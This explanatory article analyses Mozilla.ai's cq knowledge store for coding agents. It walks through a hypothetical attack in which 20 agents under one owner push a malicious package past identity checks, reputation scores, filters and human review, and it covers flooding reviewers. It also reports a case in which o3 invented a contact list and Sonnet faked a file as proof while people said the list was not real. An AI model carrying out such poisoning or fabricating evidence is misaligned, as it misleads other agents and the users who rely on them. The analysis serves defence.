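Mozilla.ai announced cq in March 2026 and later opened a hosted service, cq exchange. The launch post, *cq exchange*, explains that users log in with GitHub or Google, create time-limited keys for their agents, and accept or reject what those agents propose for a private area. Any agent could search the Global Commons, but only Mozilla.ai could add to it.

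| Safeguard | Plan | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Show who runs each agent, and for which organisation | GitHub or Google login |
| Reputation | Favour confirmations from varied, independent sources | Fixed changes of +0.1 and −0.15 |
| Anomaly detection | Flag owners who contribute unusually much | Absent from the reviewed code |
| Filters | Screen entries at proposal, promotion and search | Absent from the reviewed code |
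| Human review | Approve every promotion | Users review private entries; Mozilla.ai curates public ones |

The code review covers a single version, and later versions may do more. The reviewed version included a safety check called VIBE, but only as an instruction to the agent writing the entry. The launch page that angpt shared in the *Show HN* section of the forum Hacker News also has a notice about a partnership to use VIBE✓ to help review entries before they enter shared memory.

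In November 2026, the *Introduction* in cq's documentation still listed public nominations and shared areas for organisations on the hosted service as future work. Organisations that want a shared store can run their own server.

### Twenty agents promote a false fix

Suppose one owner runs 20 agents and wants other people's coding agents to install a malicious package. One agent proposes the package as the fix for a common payment error, and the other 19 confirm it. In the version of cq exchange that launched, the attack would fail because the entry would stay in the owner's private area. The table covers a hypothetical version of cq that accepts public nominations and has all its planned safeguards.

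| Stage | What would stop the attack | What it needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The store links all 20 agents to one owner | Rented identities or shell companies |
| Proposal | A filter recognises the package as malicious | A new package, described in plain words |
| Confirmation | The store counts one organisation, not 19 agents | Several apparent organisations |
| Anomaly detection | The owner's activity stands out | A slow pace and many harmless entries |
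| Human review | A reviewer tests the package thoroughly | A package that really fixes the error |
| Search | Readers see a warning that the entry is disputed or old | Few flags and occasional new confirmations |

The identity check matters most because the later stages rely on it. If the owner can pass the 20 agents off as belonging to five companies, the store will count them as five independent witnesses. The company route's first review wouldn't help, since each fake company would review its own entries.

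The filters described in *Architecture*, cq's design document, look for personal data, prompt injection, bias towards a vendor and poor quality. The false fix may contain none of these. Every entry also has a field for a recommended action, where "Install this package" would be ordinary, so a filter can't reject an entry just because it gives an instruction.

With the simple scoring in the reviewed code, five confirmations would raise the entry's confidence from 0.5 to 1. If the score can't go above 1, four flags from honest agents would then lower it to 0.4. But the attacker could use four flags to do the same to the correct fix.

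The planned scoring is much better at stopping a single owner. Under *Architecture*, confirmations from three agents in three independent organisations outweigh 800 from two organisations. An attacker would therefore gain more from three convincing organisations than from hundreds of extra agents. The design would also show which model families the confirming agents use. This could help expose honest agents that share a mistake, but an attacker can run its agents on several models.

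Anomaly detection would catch an impatient attacker but could miss a patient one. In the comments on the *Show HN* post by cq developer peteski22, a user called raphman warned that a network of bots could build trust by submitting trivial entries. If each of the 20 agents posts one true but minor fix a week, together they will have more than 1,000 good entries after a year, without any of them being unusually active.

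A human reviewer might still stop the false fix. But Wilson acknowledges that reviewers can't recreate the conditions in which the agent made its discovery, so they can judge only whether an entry looks correct, general and safe. A well-written entry about a package that fixes the error would probably look fine.

The plan to merge similar entries could even help the attacker. Software would group nominations that make the same point and draft a combined entry for the reviewer to check. If three fake companies each described the false fix in different words, it would look to the reviewer as if three companies had each discovered the same fix.

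The owner might also become a reviewer. Wilson suggests giving experienced contributors the right to review, and taking it away if readers often flag the entries they approve. *Architecture* specifies that a contributor's reputation doesn't reduce how closely its entries are checked, so a good record wouldn't exempt the false fix from review. But a good record could let the owner approve the fix from another account. cq's rules forbid people to review their own entries, but the store can enforce this only if it can link accounts that belong to the same person.

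Once the entry is public, its confidence starts to fall after 90 days without a new confirmation. One of the owner's agents could prevent this by confirming the entry every three months.

### Deposits and confirmations

Wilson also considers deposits, but warns that rich companies could "pay to pollute", accepting the loss to spread advice such as "Always use our API". If each of the 20 agents deposits $200 and the store keeps all of it, their owner loses $4,000, which is little compared with $50,000 in extra sales. Wilson would therefore give deposits less weight than independent confirmations and human review.

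Wilson also suggests making new claims hard to submit and confirmations easy. This would discourage people from submitting many new entries, but the attack makes only one new claim and relies on 19 easy confirmations.

A more basic objection is that even an honest confirmation may show only that an entry has spread, not that it is true. Mozilla.ai promised in its original *cq* announcement that "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." In the *Show HN* discussion, a commenter called popey replied that an agent can follow bad advice for several steps before anything fails. The malicious package is an extreme case, because nothing visibly fails.

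A confirmation would be better evidence if it recorded what the agent had done, such as running a payment test.

### How flooding can close the store

Techstrong.it reports that some developers doubt cq's safeguards can scale in an open system. Human review is the clearest example. If a store receives 10,000 proposals a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take about 333 hours in total. That would require about 42 people working eight hours a day without a break.

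Wilson wants reviewing to feel light, with batches of two or three entries at convenient moments. If each volunteer reviewed three batches of three entries a day, the store would need about 1,100 volunteers every day.

An attacker can exploit this limit without getting any false entries approved. Suppose a store's five reviewers can together handle 1,200 proposals a day, and honest agents submit 1,000 a day. If an attacker adds 9,000 worthless proposals one day, 8,800 proposals are still waiting at the end of it. The reviewers can handle only 200 more a day than honest agents submit, so they need 44 days to catch up. If each worthless proposal costs a cent, the attack costs $90.

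A flood can also make false entries more likely to get through. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They recommend capping each reviewer's workload and inserting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. When the workload exceeds the cap, the operator has to add reviewers, pause less important agents or slow the system down, though a slowdown may be what the attacker wants.

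Another commenter on *Show HN* asked whether cq would limit the number of proposals per identity. With a limit of ten a day, the 20 agents could submit 200 proposals a day, and submitting 9,000 in a day would require 900 identities. If the limit applied to each owner instead, the 20 agents could submit only ten between them.

The store could also test proposed fixes automatically, in isolated environments with dummy data. At 5 cents each, 10,000 tests a day would cost $500, much less than 42 salaries. People would then have fewer fixes to review, although the malicious package could still pass the tests.

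### One organisation, a federation or an open network

How well these defences work depends on who can add entries. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, distinguish three tiers of governance, each corresponding to a kind of store.

| | One organisation | Federation with agreed rules | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | The organisation's agents | Members' agents | Anyone's agents |
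| Basis for trust | The organisation knows each agent | Members accept shared rules and checks | Evidence, or no trust at all |
| Response to the 20 agents | The operator can switch them off | Other members can hold their owner to account | The owner may remain unknown |
| Main weakness | Shared mistakes and hijacked agents | Members can't inspect each other's agents | Nobody can keep an attacker out |

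Sybil attacks are the smallest threat to a store run by one organisation, but its agents can still mislead each other. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

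In a federation, several organisations agree on rules and share some infrastructure. They might require every agent to have a verified owner, sign records of what their agents do, report attacks to each other and test the whole system together. If the 20 agents belong to a member, the others can trace them and demand an explanation. The members also need to agree on what terms such as "confirmed" mean. One company's agents might confirm a fix only after running it, while another's might do so after reading it and finding it plausible. Without a shared definition, the store will count both in the same way.

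In an open network, no one has the authority to impose such rules. Participants can adopt voluntary standards, but an attacker can ignore them. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown agent as a possible adversary. They also report that when language models summarise feedback for a reputation system, the summaries tend to give praise too much weight compared with criticism. A reliable system would need to reward honest complaints as well as resist Sybil attacks. Reid and colleagues found no deployed system that did both as of August 2026.

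cq exchange opened as a mixture of these types. Anyone could read its public entries, as in an open network, but a single organisation wrote them. It will face the problems of an open network only when outsiders can contribute.

### What stricter entry costs

Keeping outsiders out limits what a store can cover. Mozilla.ai's staff can't encounter every software problem, and the company acknowledges in its launch post that a shared store can't stay relevant if they are its only source. Requiring several confirmations excludes rare problems in particular. Suppose 500 organisations use the store, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a certain error in a given month. On average, it would take six months for three of them to meet it. Until then, the first organisation's correct fix would lack the confirmations it needed.

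Human review also takes time. A two-day wait does little harm to an entry about a permanent quirk in Stripe's interface, but a report that Mill Bridge is flooded would be useless by then. A store for urgent reports can't rely on people to approve each one, so it has to depend more on identity checks and confirmation from second observers.

Much of the burden of these defences falls on newcomers. A minimum track record stops an attacker from using new accounts immediately, but it also blocks an honest developer who has just joined and found a serious bug. A large company can pay high charges for new claims more easily than a student can. Wilson's lighter review for individuals would be fairer, but an attacker could pose as an individual to get it.

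A store could instead publish new entries immediately and label them as unreviewed. This would preserve coverage and speed and give newcomers a chance, but agents would have to judge the entries they read.

### What a reading agent can do for itself

An agent doesn't have to accept a store's confidence score. Several habits would make it harder to mislead, whatever the store's own defences.

- It can count principals instead of accounts. Wilson's sample entry has confirmations from 847 agents in 312 organisations, so 312 is the better starting point. If an agent can't tell who owns a group of accounts, the cautious choice is to count the whole group as one witness. It will sometimes undervalue honest witnesses as a result.
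- It can treat reports as data, not as orders. The recommended action in a cq entry is a suggestion to evaluate against the task its principal gave it. Reid and colleagues describe a further precaution, in which a separate agent with no power to act reads and paraphrases untrusted text first. Like a filter, this works better against hidden commands than against false claims.
- It can choose its own sources for checking. To verify a package, it should look in the library's official documentation, not follow a link in the entry or ask the accounts that confirmed it.
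- It can match its caution to the possible damage. Trying a different setting in an isolated copy of a project is easy to undo. Installing a package that can read passwords is not, so the agent should ask its principal first.
- It can confirm only what it has tested, and record how. An agent that has merely read an entry should leave the count alone. If its test fails, it should flag the entry and describe the failure, so that the next reader has more to go on than a lower score.
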